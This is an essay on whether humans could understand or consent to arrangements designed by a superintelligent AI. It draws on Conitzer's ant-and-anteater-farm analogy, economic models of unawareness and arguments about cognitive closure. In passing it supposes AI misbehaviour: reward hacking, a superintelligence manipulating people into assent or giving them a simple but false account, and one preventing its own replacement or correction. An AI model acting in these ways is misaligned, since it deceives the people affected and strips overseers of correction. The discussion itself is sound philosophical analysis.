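# Whether humans could understand or consent to arrangements designed by a superintelligent AI

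## The ants, the anteater farms and the question of consent

Ethics, political philosophy and AI safety research all bear on whether humans could understand or consent to arrangements designed by a superintelligent AI. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody is known to have built one. An arrangement is a lasting set of rules, institutions or actions that shapes the lives of those under it, such as a tax system or a hospital's method of allocating organs. People already live under many arrangements that they only partly understand. They are usually assumed to be capable of understanding them if someone explained them, and much legal and medical thinking about consent relies on that assumption. A superintelligence might design an arrangement that humans could not understand no matter how much it was explained.

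In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, imagines that ants once had the power to shape what humans care about, and he writes short "memoirs" in the voice of the resulting humans. In the second memoir, these humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater, so they farm anteaters on a significant fraction of the land and set aside a proportional amount for ant colonies. They drop an anteater suddenly beside a colony, which makes the kill as satisfying as possible, and then spear it. Sometimes the spears come too late and the anteater eats many ants first. The narrator reports real sadness about this, but the humans have tuned the process for average satisfaction and continue it. The ants do not understand the situation, and the narrator adds that even with an explanation they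 would have had "no way even to understand the concept of an anteater farm".

The problem is what the humans find rewarding. The ants needed protection from anteaters, and they got humans who enjoy killing anteaters. This protected the ants only until the humans thought of breeding anteaters to kill. AI researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to collect its reward without delivering what the reward stood for. Their standard example is an AI with the goal of making paperclips that turns every available resource into them. Conitzer thinks such examples leave something out, because a reader can see that people should have expected the paperclip outcome, whereas the ants could not have foreseen the farms or understood an explanation of them afterwards. He suspects that the same might be true of humans under a superintelligence, who might never be able to know what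 had happened to them. If the ants did somehow understand their position, he writes, they would think it worse than having no humans around.

### What Conitzer set out to show

Conitzer questions the plan of telling a superintelligence, in one way or another, what is important and having it act accordingly. This is usually called alignment, a term he uses narrowly. Humans would count as aligned with ants if they did what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, but not if they looked after ants according to human ideas of what is good for an ant. Alignment in this sense is supposed to leave people with significant control over what happens, rather than handing over the future and hoping for the best. He claims it would be hard to instruct a superintelligence sensibly, because it would probably have options that no human had imagined and that human concepts fit badly.

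He sets aside two better-known worries: that the AI would not follow its instructions, and that it might be wrong to make it follow them, since an AI could have interests that deserve weight. He also mostly sets aside a third, that the AI would take its instructions too literally, though the anteater farms are an example of this. The difficulty he raises would remain even if the AI were willing and took its instructions in the right spirit.

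The argument rests on three large assumptions. Conitzer supposes that alignment is technically feasible, in whatever form a given memoir needs, and asks only whether anybody should want the result. He also assumes that the AI is to serve humans and that human brains stay roughly as they are. Under this last assumption, which he calls "no cyborgs and no biohacking", knowledge, culture and tools may develop, and people may talk to the AI much as they talk to each other, but nobody merges with it or gets a better mind from it. It matters most for consent, because people who could acquire the missing concepts by surgery would not stay in the ants' position for long.

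Conitzer needs an analogy because he can't give an example of an option that no human could think of. Any option he described would be one that a human had thought of. He therefore uses the gap between ants and humans. Readers easily understand the anteater farm, see that an ant never could, and get some idea of how something else might understand options that humans can't. Seven memoirs apply the analogy to different kinds of alignment, from humans who only build bridges and guard colonies to a council that debates what ants would want if they understood physics. He finds none of them completely satisfactory.

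Ants were already a common comparison before Conitzer used them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes an older warning against placing humanity "in the position of those ants". The comparison usually conveys how large the difference in ability might be. Conitzer adds humans whose whole purpose is to serve the ants, and the ants still fare badly. His analogy can show what the predicament would be like, but not that humans will ever be in it, and he does not claim otherwise. He assumes a superintelligence roughly as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, and he suspects that many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind.

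Conitzer noted in the preprint, dated 23 August 2025, that a later version would appear as chapter 17 of a Wiley-Blackwell collection. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli (2026) have since published it in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which came out in paperback on 19 January 2026. The wording may have changed, but the editors' summary of the printed chapter matches the preprint in its aim, its method and the worries it puts aside.

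Books in this series normally pair two opposing authors on each question, but Conitzer's chapter stands alone in its part of the book. The next two chapters, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Roman Yampolskiy, share a separate part on whether alignment would guarantee control. According to Nyholm and colleagues, Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence without sacrificing either safety or capability. Conitzer's chapter assumes that somebody has managed to do this and examines what they would get.

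### From instruction to consent

All of this concerns how to instruct a superintelligence, and the preprint never uses the word "consent." Conitzer comes closest to the idea in a footnote to his conclusion. He reasons that if there are moral facts, a superintelligence is more likely than people to discover what is right, and people may then feel more comfortable leaving themselves in its hands. But he asks whether people are willing to let humanity gradually go extinct and a society of lizards fill the universe, if that turned out to be the right thing. An outcome could therefore be right even if the people living through it were unwilling, and consent concerns their willingness.

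In Conitzer's story, the anteater farms get ants killed, and the ants never agreed to the farms. A small change to the story separates these two complaints. Suppose that no released anteater ever eats an ant, and that the farms happen to keep wild anteaters away, so the colonies do better than they ever did. The farms then do the ants no harm, and an instruction to protect the ants has succeeded even by the ants' own standard. But the ants still have not agreed to live beside a breeding operation for their predators. They could not have agreed, and they have no way of objecting if the humans change the system tomorrow. Someone who thinks that only outcomes count would have no complaint left, while someone who thinks that a party should have a say in what others do with its life and home would still object, provided that the party is capable of having a say.

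That proviso marks a difference between ants and people. Nobody wrongs a real ant by failing to ask for its consent. But adults have a say over their own lives, and many moral views count it as a loss when somebody takes that away, even if they end up better off. So consent is in one respect a more pressing question for humans under a superintelligence than for ants.

### Consent, assent and understanding

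Consent is voluntary permission, given with enough understanding, that makes acceptable what would otherwise wrong the person giving it. A woman who drives off in her neighbour's car without his permission has stolen it, but if he told her that morning that she could have it until six, she has borrowed it. The drive is the same either way, and his consent only gives up his own claim against her taking the car. It does not make the drive safe or sensible, and it does not remove other people's claims, so he cannot give her permission to take his brother's car.

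Permission also has limits, so permission to do something until six does not extend to Sunday. It covers roughly what the giver had in mind, which is why understanding belongs in the definition. If permission could cover things the giver had no idea of, anyone could get permission for anything by wording the request vaguely enough. People do still give permission under very loose descriptions. A diner who tells the chef to bring whatever is good has consented to eel, even though he didn't think of it, because he knows the sort of thing kitchens serve and eel is within that range. If people told a superintelligence to do whatever was best for them, it is far from clear that they would know the range of things it might do.

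Permission must also be voluntary. A signature given at gunpoint is not permission, and manipulation can invalidate consent as thoroughly as force. A superintelligent AI could manipulate people into accepting an arrangement even if they understood it well enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports a concern that AI systems might prey on human weaknesses and reliably override people's judgment and values. If the AI that designed an arrangement could have produced a "yes" at will, that "yes" is poor evidence of what anybody wanted.

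Understanding, for this purpose, means knowing what one is agreeing to well enough to use that knowledge. A tenant may be able to recite that she and her flatmate are "jointly and severally liable" for the rent, but she understands the clause only when she knows that the landlord can collect all of it from her if her flatmate disappears. She can then compare signing with not signing, and notice later if the landlord demands something the lease does not cover. She does not need to know the history of property law. Understanding comes in degrees, and a person can understand the consequences of something well but its workings poorly, as most people with a pacemaker do. The ants understand neither the consequences of the farms nor their workings. They cannot compare life beside the farms with life without them, and presumably they cannot tell a farmed anteater from a wild one.

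Assent is agreement or willing cooperation from a party that does not understand enough to consent. A six-year-old holds out her arm for a vaccination because the nurse has told her that it will sting and will stop her from getting ill, but her father gives the permission. Her willingness still matters, because nobody has to hold her down, and a good nurse would stop and reconsider if she screamed. Assent is easily mistaken for consent because both can be expressed by saying "yes". People who lived contentedly under an arrangement they could not understand would be assenting to it rather than consenting, even if a survey found nearly all of them happy.

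Much thinking about consent starts from patients and doctors, but writers disagree about whether medicine's lessons apply to AI. In the volume by Nyholm and colleagues, Paula Boddington argues that long-established fields of practical ethics can be useful to the ethics of AI. Thomas Grote is largely sceptical that bioethics can offer guidance on method, because he thinks the ethical issues in AI have a different structure. Although a doctor knows more than her patient, they have the same kind of brain and the patient might have studied medicine, which is at least one clear difference from a human dealing with a superintelligence.

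A chess program on an ordinary phone is a partial example of superintelligence, since it can beat any human alive at chess but is useless for almost everything else. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead nearly everywhere, though definitions differ in how much they require. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), which classes superintelligence among the "speculated developments" of AI, requires superhuman performance only in several domains. Nyholm and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describe an AI that would greatly outperform people on many or most of a wide variety of tasks and could improve itself unassisted. Conitzer's definition is the most demanding. An AI that was superhuman in several domains might be perfectly able to make its plans clear to people, but one that stood to people as people stand to ants would, almost by definition,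 sometimes be unable to.

### An act, an arrangement, a designer

People consent to something in particular, and in the story of the farms the ants might have had to accept three different things: humans killing a given anteater, humans running the farms, and, before either of those, somebody making humans enjoy killing anteaters.

An ant that could think about the killing of anteaters would presumably welcome each one. From the colony, it would see humans with spears kill an anteater. If the humans had asked permission each time, the ants would have given it, but even all those permissions together would not have covered the farms. A single act mostly begins and ends within sight, and the person judging it can often rely on experience of similar acts, as a patient can when deciding whether to let a dentist fill a tooth.

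Permission for an arrangement has to be more general than permission for a single act, because an arrangement lasts. A woman who joins a pension scheme at twenty-five accepts rules that will govern payments forty years later, in circumstances that neither she nor the managers could list, so it matters a good deal whether she can leave. Arrangements also tend to bind people who never agreed to them, as a constitution binds the grandchildren of those who voted for it. And an arrangement can consist of acts that each look fine to the less capable party. To know what they are accepting, that party has to ask about the pattern the acts form, which they may be unable to see.

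Agreeing to create the designer is a further step. Suppose a widow puts her property into an irrevocable trust, choosing a trustee and giving up the power to take the property back. She has consented to the trust. If the trustee later sells the house, it would be a stretch to say that she consented to the sale when she signed, though not a ridiculous one, since she knew that trustees sometimes sell houses. People who agreed to the creation of a superintelligence could not list the things it might do. Conitzer's remark that the ants, had they understood, would have preferred to have no humans around is a judgment about whether to have the designer at all.

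People would decide whether to create a designer before the gap in understanding exists, while everyone in the discussion is human and can follow everyone else. It might also be the last decision of its kind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Bostrom's claim that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. If he is right, nobody could then withdraw the permission, so granting it calls for more care than granting one that expires. A friendly superintelligence might leave people free to change their minds, but the people deciding would not know for certain which kind they were about to get.

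### What a judge of such a case has to settle

A court, regulator or legislature would have to answer four questions to decide whether a less capable party has consented to something that a more capable one designed. The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions easy or pointless.

1. What kind of gap lies between the parties? A party may lack a fact, in which case somebody can tell it the fact. Or it may lack the very idea, in which case there is nothing to tell it in. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* deals with the milder kind: the AI knows the true state of affairs at no cost, the human does not, and the AI has to convince the human of it. The human in that setting can at least follow the question. The ants never got as far as a question.

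2. How much understanding does consent require here? Filling a tooth requires little. The creation of a designer that nobody can dismiss presumably requires a lot. A judge who sets the standard very high will have to say that hardly anyone has ever consented to surgery, and a judge who sets it very low will accept signatures from people who had no idea what they were signing.

3. Who checks the explanation? What the less capable party understands may be only what the designer has told it, and a true account can still mislead. The humans in the memoir could have told the ants, with perfect honesty, that they kill every anteater they find near a colony.

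4. What replaces consent if it fails? Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the strength of what he would have agreed to, which philosophers call hypothetical consent. Parents decide for a small child and look for her assent. A judge may also conclude that nothing can replace consent in the case at hand, so that the designer has to leave the arrangement alone, or that nobody should make the designer in the first place. For the ants, Conitzer's original difficulty returns at this point, because whoever decides on their behalf will be weighing options for which the ants have no concepts.

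## Distinguishing what a party does not know from what it cannot conceive

A party can fail to understand an arrangement for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. A man buying a house may not know that the roof leaks. He knows what roofs and leaks are, he could have asked, and the seller could tell him in one sentence. A Portuguese patient in a London hospital may know what an appendix is and still be unable to read a form about hers because it is in English. She needs an interpreter but, like the buyer, doesn't have to learn a new idea.

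Sometimes a party lacks a concept but could learn it, and then the remedy is teaching. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, mention a doctor who, fifty years before they wrote, was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. The word would have meant nothing to her, but she already knew about infections and could have learned the rest quickly. They do not mean a doctor who is asked "What is AIDS?" and cannot answer, since hearing the question would make her aware that there was something she did not know.

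A party may also be unable to acquire a concept at all. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans are allowed to inform the ants but not act for them. They eventually tell the ants where food and predators are, but they never manage to explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. Philosophers speak of cognitive closure when a mind cannot form the concepts that a truth requires, whatever anyone teaches it. The remaining options are to alter the mind, have someone else decide on its behalf, or drop the arrangement.

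The house buyer can wonder about the roof, and the patient can see that she cannot read the form. The doctor and the ants cannot notice what they lack, because wondering about something requires already having the idea of it. An outsider may also find it hard to tell whether someone is like the doctor or like the ants, since a lesson can fail because the pupil is unable to learn or because the teacher was bad.

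### Unawareness in economics

Economists use "unawareness" to mean lacking the idea of a possibility, as opposed to being unsure whether it is true. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of this research, compares it with two milder conditions. Under risk, a person can list everything relevant that might happen and assign each item a probability, as at a roulette table. Under ambiguity, she has the full list but has trouble assigning probabilities. Under unawareness, her list leaves out some relevant possibilities.

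Contracts are one reason for economists to care about this. When the economist Oliver Hart planned his own home, he did not foresee that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wanted one. Dekel and colleagues borrow the case from him. A man who never considers such regulations does not know that they will stop him, but it would be absurd, they remark, to say that he knows that he does not know it. This extra layer of ignorance makes unawareness hard to model.

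The usual model starts with a set of states, written Ω. Each state describes one way the world might be, and an event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of states in which it rains. For any event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the party knows that E has happened. The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬K(E) is the set of states in which the party does not know that E has happened.

Dekel and colleagues illustrate the model with a variation on Sherlock Holmes. Last night a man broke in, a dog broke in, or nobody did. A man would have made the household dog bark, and a strange dog would have made the cat howl. Dr Watson draws the right conclusion from a bark or a howl. If the night is quiet, Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson does not realise that the silence is evidence and still thinks all three possible. Watson therefore knows that a man broke in only when he hears the bark.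 He knows that he lacks this knowledge only when he hears the howl, because then he knows that the intruder was a dog. On the quiet night he neither knows that a man broke in nor knows that he does not know it, so he seems to be in the same position as the man with the driveway.

Dekel and colleagues show why models of this kind fail to capture unawareness, though many economists thought they might succeed. Suppose Watson counts as unaware of an event if he does not know it, does not know that he does not know it, and so on without end. By this definition, he is unaware of the human intruder on the quiet night, but he is aware of being unaware of the intruder. This is a problem because, although a person may well know that he is missing something, he cannot know that the particular thing he is missing is a human intruder.

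### The theorem and its proof

To test whether another definition of unawareness would do better, Dekel and colleagues leave U undefined and require only that it meet three conditions for every event E. Here ⊆ means "lies within", ∩ means "and", and ∅ is the empty set.

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). A party that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
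- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. In no state does the party know that it is unaware of E in particular.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). A party that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Standard models of knowledge add an assumption called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω. Since Ω contains every state, it is the event that cannot fail to happen, or in words the trivial truth, such as "either it will rain or it will not". Necessitation means that the party always knows the trivial truth. With this added, the party can never be unaware of anything:

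1. By AU introspection, U(E) lies within U(U(E)).
2. Plausibility holds for every event, so it holds for the event U(E). If the party is unaware of U(E), it does not know that it does not know U(E). In symbols, U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) contains no states, so ¬K(U(E)) contains all of them and is the same set as Ω. It follows that ¬K(¬K(U(E))) is the same set as ¬K(Ω).
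4. By necessitation, the party knows Ω in every state, so ¬K(Ω) is empty.

The full chain is U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅. So, for any event E, there is no state in which the party is unaware of E.

The problem is the sentence "the party does not know that it is unaware of E". KU introspection makes this sentence true in every state, so it is equivalent to the trivial truth in the model, and necessitation implies that the party knows it. But the party would have to think of E to know this sentence.

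Schipper points out that necessitation also holds for ordinary probabilistic beliefs. A probability model begins with a complete list of outcomes whose probabilities add up to one, and whoever holds those probabilities has the whole list in mind. So a model in which the ants give anteater farms a very small probability, or even zero, cannot represent their position. Piermont, an economist who studies people unaware of some of their own options, argues that no model of uncertainty, however complex, can represent unawareness, because unawareness produces distinct patterns of choice.

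*Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) describes an owner who has thought of only one kind of damage to her property. She regards that damage as certain and will pay its full cost to insure against it. If the policy also covers a larger damage that she had never thought of, she will pay more. An owner who had considered the larger damage and given it a probability of zero would pay nothing extra for that coverage.

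Some theorists reject Dekel and colleagues' conclusion. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an unaware party's knowledge violates necessitation anyway, so necessitation cannot count against the standard model. Rathke also proposes a revised version of the model that allows for unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and concedes a possible problem for only one of them. But Dekel and colleagues' second theorem replaces necessitation with the weaker requirement that a party aware of a proposition knows the trivial truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Under this requirement and the same three conditions, a party in the standard model that is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing. A defender of the standard model therefore has to give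 up this weaker requirement or one of the three conditions. I think the dispute matters less for consent than for modelling, since neither side gives the unaware party a way to weigh what it has not thought of.

### A separate set of states for each vocabulary

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the standard model's use of states as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the party's own, although an unaware party's descriptions ought to leave things out. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) therefore replaces the single set of states with several, ordered by how much each can express.

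Schipper explains this with the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100 each. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, but not of an innovation that would add $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. The model has four sets of states, which cover both events, only the lawsuit, only the innovation, or neither. The owner reasons in the set that covers only the lawsuit. He is ignorant in the ordinary sense about the lawsuit, because he considers both "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" possible. He is unaware of the innovation, in that none of the states he considers refers to it. He also knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit, so he imagines the buyer reasoning in the set that covers neither event.

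The proof's last step now fails, because each vocabulary has its own trivial truths. The owner knows that there either will or will not be a lawsuit, but he does not know that there either will or will not be an innovation, because he has never thought of one.

Each state in a richer set also determines a state in each poorer one. Deleting every mention of the innovation leaves the owner's description, but he cannot restore what is missing from that description alone. Likewise, humans who run anteater farms can work out how things look from the colony, but the ants cannot do the reverse. But the same model would fit the doctor who had not heard of AIDS, because it represents which ideas a party has. A judge would still have to find out whether the party could learn the others.

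### When the better-informed side keeps quiet

In Filiz-Ozbay's model, an insurer knows every possible cause of damage and how likely each is. The property owner has thought of only some of them and does not suspect that the insurer knows of more. The policy can make her aware of others, as when a homeowner who has never thought about tsunamis reads that her policy covers them.

With only one insurer, there is always an equilibrium (a state in which neither side would gain by acting differently) where he mentions nothing new to the owner. Requiring him to add a clause excluding "anything not specified here" would not help, because if the policy already lists every damage she has thought of, she will believe that the clause excludes nothing.

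Naming a new risk can also mislead the owner by leading her to overestimate it. She has to guess its probability, and her main clue is that the insurer expects to profit from the policy. In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, the property is worth 1,000 and the owner has thought only of a damage that costs 100, which has a probability of 0.99. Another damage, which costs 900, has a probability of 0.01. If the insurer doesn't mention the larger damage, he can charge 100 and expects to make 1. If he mentions it and she concludes that its probability is 0.99, she will pay 895.96 for a policy that costs him 108 on average.

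A warier owner would ask why the insurer told her about the larger damage. If it were as likely as she believes, he could expect only 3.96 from this policy, but he could have expected 99 by keeping quiet and insuring her against the smaller damage alone. When Filiz-Ozbay requires owners to reason like this, the overpriced policy is no longer an equilibrium, though the equilibrium in which the insurer keeps quiet remains.

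Competition between insurers helps inform the owner. With several equally well-informed insurers, there is an equilibrium in which all of them disclose everything and make no profit. If one of the hidden damages is bad enough compared with those the owner knows about, every symmetric equilibrium (one in which all the insurers make the same offer) reveals at least something to her. However, the model assumes "no language barrier", so the owner understands a risk as soon as the policy names it. Ants would not understand the words "anteater farm" in a contract, even if every rival farmer included them.

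In *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, von Thadden and Zhao (2012) study an employee who follows habit in some part of her work, such as how carefully she maintains her tools, because she has not noticed that she has a choice. If the habit is close to what her employer wants, he does best to say nothing, because once she sees the choice he has to pay her to choose what he wants. If her habit makes her far too lazy or far too diligent, he tells her. If he cannot tell which employees are aware, he keeps quiet when few are, and he may inform everyone when many are.

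Von Thadden and Zhao see no exploitation here, since the employee is unaware only of her own options. In their model, telling her about them would not make her better off, and a public campaign to inform employees would not increase welfare. I accept this as an answer to a complaint about her welfare, but not to one about consent, because her employer made a choice about her work that she did not know existed.

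An unusual contract can make an unaware party suspect that she is missing something. When an employer offers two contracts side by side, an unaware employee may not see why there are two. Von Thadden and Zhao suppose that she may then doubt her understanding of the job, start thinking and, with some probability, work out what she had missed. This gives the employer a reason to inform everyone or to offer a single contract that does not arouse suspicion. *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (2013) also allows for an unaware party who turns down a contract because it seems too good to be true.

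A party that suspects a problem may still be unable to understand it. Von Thadden and Zhao cite an early version of Board and Chung's *Object-based unawareness* (2022) for the difference between a "slip of mind", which ends as soon as the party reads a description, and "clueless" unawareness, which no description ends. They treat these as the two extremes of a training cost, which is zero for a slip of mind and infinite for clueless unawareness. A suspicious employee can usually find out what is wrong with an offer, but a suspicious ant could only refuse it.

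Zhao, in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, finds that a less aware investor tends to delegate more projects to an expert, which gives the expert more reason to keep her unaware. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, consider an unaware party who sets the terms. If she has failed to imagine only that some of the people she might hire have lower costs than she thinks, none of them tells her. All these models assume that the informed party looks after its own interests. A designer that wanted only what was good for the other side would have less reason to hide things, but it would still have to explain the concepts the other side lacked.

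### The ants' deal in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that wild anteaters do 10 units of harm to the ants' colony each season. The humans offer to protect the ants. The ants picture humans with spears and expect only 3 units of harm, from anteaters that catch some ants before a human arrives. They therefore expect the deal to leave them 7 units better off. But the humans also stage releases of farmed anteaters beside the colony, which do another 60 units of harm. The total is 63, so the ants end up 53 units worse off than with no deal.

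The ants' arithmetic is correct. They could check it again, vote on it or deliberate longer, and 3 would still be less than 10. Their calculation does not include the 60, even as an uncertain amount.

People can, however, suspect that they are missing something. Under KU introspection, a person cannot know that she is unaware of a specific event, but Schipper notes that she may still know in principle that there could be things she has not thought of. He credits Halpern and Rêgo with addressing this in 2013. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2019) develops a logic in which a person can be aware of a concept without being aware of the properties that define it, and so can reason about her own unawareness. Karni and Vierø's *Awareness Of Unawareness* offers a theory of how such a person makes decisions.

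If the ants suspect that the deal hides a harm of 60 with probability p, their expected gain is 7 − 60p, so the deal is worth taking only if p is below 7/60, or about 12 percent. But the ants can't estimate either the probability or the size of the harm. If the hidden harm were 600, the limit would fall to about 1 percent, and to know how large a harm might be, they would need some idea of what it was. They could count how often earlier deals with humans had turned out badly, but that record would be little help in judging a new kind of deal. They could also assume the worst, but if they put no limit on how bad it might be, they would refuse every deal, including the ones that would have saved them.

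Being able to leave avoids much of this problem. Suppose the ants have already had the season's protection when the staged releases begin, and they notice the harm and leave after losing 5. Their worst result is then a gain of 7 − 5 = 2.

| What happens | Cost to the ants | Compared with no deal |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 0 |
| The deal as they picture it | 3 | 7 better |
| The deal with staged releases | 63 | 53 worse |
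| The same deal, if they leave after losing 5 | 8 | 2 better |

The ants no longer need to know p or the size of the hidden harm, which might have been 60 or 6,000. But almost everything depends on whether they notice the harm and leave in time. If they lose 7 before leaving, the advantage is gone, though less than an eighth of the 60 has arrived. The timing of the benefits also matters. If the releases begin on the first day, and leaving means going back to the usual loss of 10, the ants have lost 5 and gained nothing. The probability then matters again, though the deal is worth taking for any p below 7/12, a much easier condition to meet than p below 7/60.

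The ants don't need the concept of a farm to see that more of them are dying, but to notice that the deal is harming them, they would also have to blame it for the deaths. That is hard because they are being killed by an anteater, which is exactly what they wanted protection from. A colony that loses more ants to anteaters than it used to could reasonably ask for more humans. The ants would also get no warning of a harm that arrives all at once, and they might never recognize a harm they have no concept for.

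Leaving might also be impossible. The farms cover much of the land, so a colony that moved away could easily end up beside another farm. A colony that cancelled the deal would still need the humans to remove the anteaters, so the loss stops at 5 only if the humans agree to stop it there.

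## Testing whether humans could be taught what a superintelligence understands

Whether people would ever be as badly placed as the ants depends on whether a superintelligence would know things no human could be taught. Philosophers argued about such limits, mostly in relation to consciousness and physics, long before AI made the question practical. AI researchers have since tried to teach people what a machine knows and to measure how much they learn.

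### Arguments for a fixed limit

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the usual definition of cognitive closure in 1989. A type of mind M is closed to a property P if "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P". Dogs, for example, are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness, though he considers that property as natural as any other.

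Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set out what a claim of cognitive closure requires. The obstacle must lie in the mind. Humans' inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any other creature in the same place would share it. The true theory must also be completely out of reach, even in principle. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people have not solved but could, from mysteries, which they could never solve. Closure is a stronger claim than the one Vlerick (2014) calls trivial, that some things will happen to stay unknown.

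McGinn also conjectures that the human mind has this limit because people understand a thing by breaking it into basic elements and finding the laws by which they combine, and consciousness cannot be built up from parts of the brain in this way. Even if he is right about consciousness, the argument may not extend to arrangements. A tax system or a method of allocating organs consists of parts that interact by rules, and an arrangement designed by an AI might too, though it could have far more parts.

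Thomas Nagel makes a more general argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They have a language and know plenty about the world, but they could never understand general relativity. If nobody cleverer existed, relativity would still be true, but no one could conceive of it. Nagel thinks humans are probably in the same position with some truths. His nine-year-olds are a better comparison for humans than ants are, because they can talk, keep a promise and wonder whether they are missing something.

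Nagel's argument is weak because he stipulates the limit. Adults can see what nine-year-olds fail to grasp, but nobody can observe adults' limits in the same way. It is also unclear what a mind like a nine-year-old's could learn with four hundred years, good notes and a patient teacher. The thought experiment makes a fixed limit easy to believe in, but it gives us no way to find where the limit is, or whether anything important to an arrangement lies beyond it.

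Conitzer tentatively suggests quantum physics as a real example of something "somewhat at the limits" of human comprehension, because a century of work has brought little progress towards a good intuitive understanding of it.

### Arguments that humans could learn anything

Vlerick and Boudry use quantum physics to argue the opposite. They distinguish representing a part of the world, which means having a true theory of it, from finding that theory intuitive. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to predict what particles will do, even if nobody can picture a particle that is in two places at once. On this view, people may be "psychologically closed" to quantum physics, but they are not cognitively closed to it. McGinn's evidence for closure is mostly a report of bewilderment, which Vlerick and Boudry say only shows that a theory would feel strange. They add that McGinn himself accepts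 that humans have access to the most counterintuitive theories of modern physics.

This seems a good answer to Conitzer's example, because the ants can do nothing with the idea of infectious disease, whereas people use quantum physics to build lasers. Quantum physics may also come to seem less strange. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observes that it was once just as counterintuitive that the earth moves or that microscopic organisms can kill people.

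The distinction helps less when a superintelligence presents people with a theory. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics themselves and know how its parts fit together. If an AI printed a correct theory of an economy in ten million pages, people would have the theory but be unable to follow it. Vlerick and Boudry would not count this as understanding, because they require a coherent web of ideas about the subject. So their argument removes one bad reason for believing in closure, and they concede in a footnote that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything. They also describe the reverse case, in which people fully understand a false theory, as astronomers once understood Ptolemy's account of the heavens. A superintelligence could put people in that position by giving them a simple but false account of an arrangement it had designed.

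Donald Davidson gave a different argument against a fixed limit in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He doubted that anyone can make sense of concepts that cannot be translated into our own. To interpret a stranger's speech, a listener has to match the sentences the stranger accepts with sentences of her own, and to start, she must assume that most of his beliefs are true. If no matching works at all, she has no reason to think she is hearing a language, so any evidence that a language is untranslatable is equally evidence that it is not a language.

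Nagel replied by imagining a philosopher among his nine-year-olds, a "Davidson junior", who uses this argument to conclude that nothing lies beyond what nine-year-olds can conceive. He would be wrong, and adult philosophers who reason the same way might be too. We could also have evidence of thought without being able to translate it. If two AI systems exchanged messages that nobody could translate, and working fusion reactors regularly followed, it would be unreasonable to call the messages noise.

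Davidson's argument is more persuasive about total failures of translation than partial ones. An AI trained on human writing would presumably share most human concepts, so people could talk to it about nearly everything. Davidson concluded only that, when translation partly fails, no sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. That conclusion is little help to people deciding whether to accept an arrangement, because they could understand 95 percent of it and still miss the part that harms them.

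In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. Part of his argument is that the brain is a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run if it has enough memory and time. He concludes that a superintelligence could be ahead of people only in speed and memory, and that people can use machines to get more of both. He regards the belief that some explainable truths would still be beyond human understanding as little better than a belief in the supernatural.

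However, running a program is different from understanding what it does. A clerk with a rule book and unlimited paper could carry out every step of a superintelligence's calculation by hand and eventually reach the right answer, with no idea what it meant. Very simple machines with unlimited paper are also universal in this technical sense, so universality cannot be what separates people from ants. Deutsch also thinks that people, unlike other animals, can create explanations, and that no higher form of this ability exists. Someone who believes human understanding has a fixed limit would deny that last claim. An explanation might require a person to hold two hundred ideas in mind at once, and writing them all in a notebook would not let her see how they fit together.

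People seldom think without tools such as notebooks. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The End of Science?* that the devices people use to extend their minds can be combined with no obvious limit. They ask anyone who claims that a mystery is permanently beyond human understanding to show that no possible combination of devices would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could show that, so no such claim could meet their standard. That may be fair in philosophy of science, where giving up too early does real harm, but it would be a poor rule for consent. A surgeon who wants a patient's permission has to make sure that the patient understands the operation, even if the patient can't prove that it is incomprehensible.

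### Subjects that take too long to learn

*The end of inquiry?* raises the possibility that science will gradually slow down without ever reaching an absolute limit. Even if Deutsch is right that nothing is beyond human understanding in principle, people might be unable to understand an arrangement before they had to accept or refuse it.

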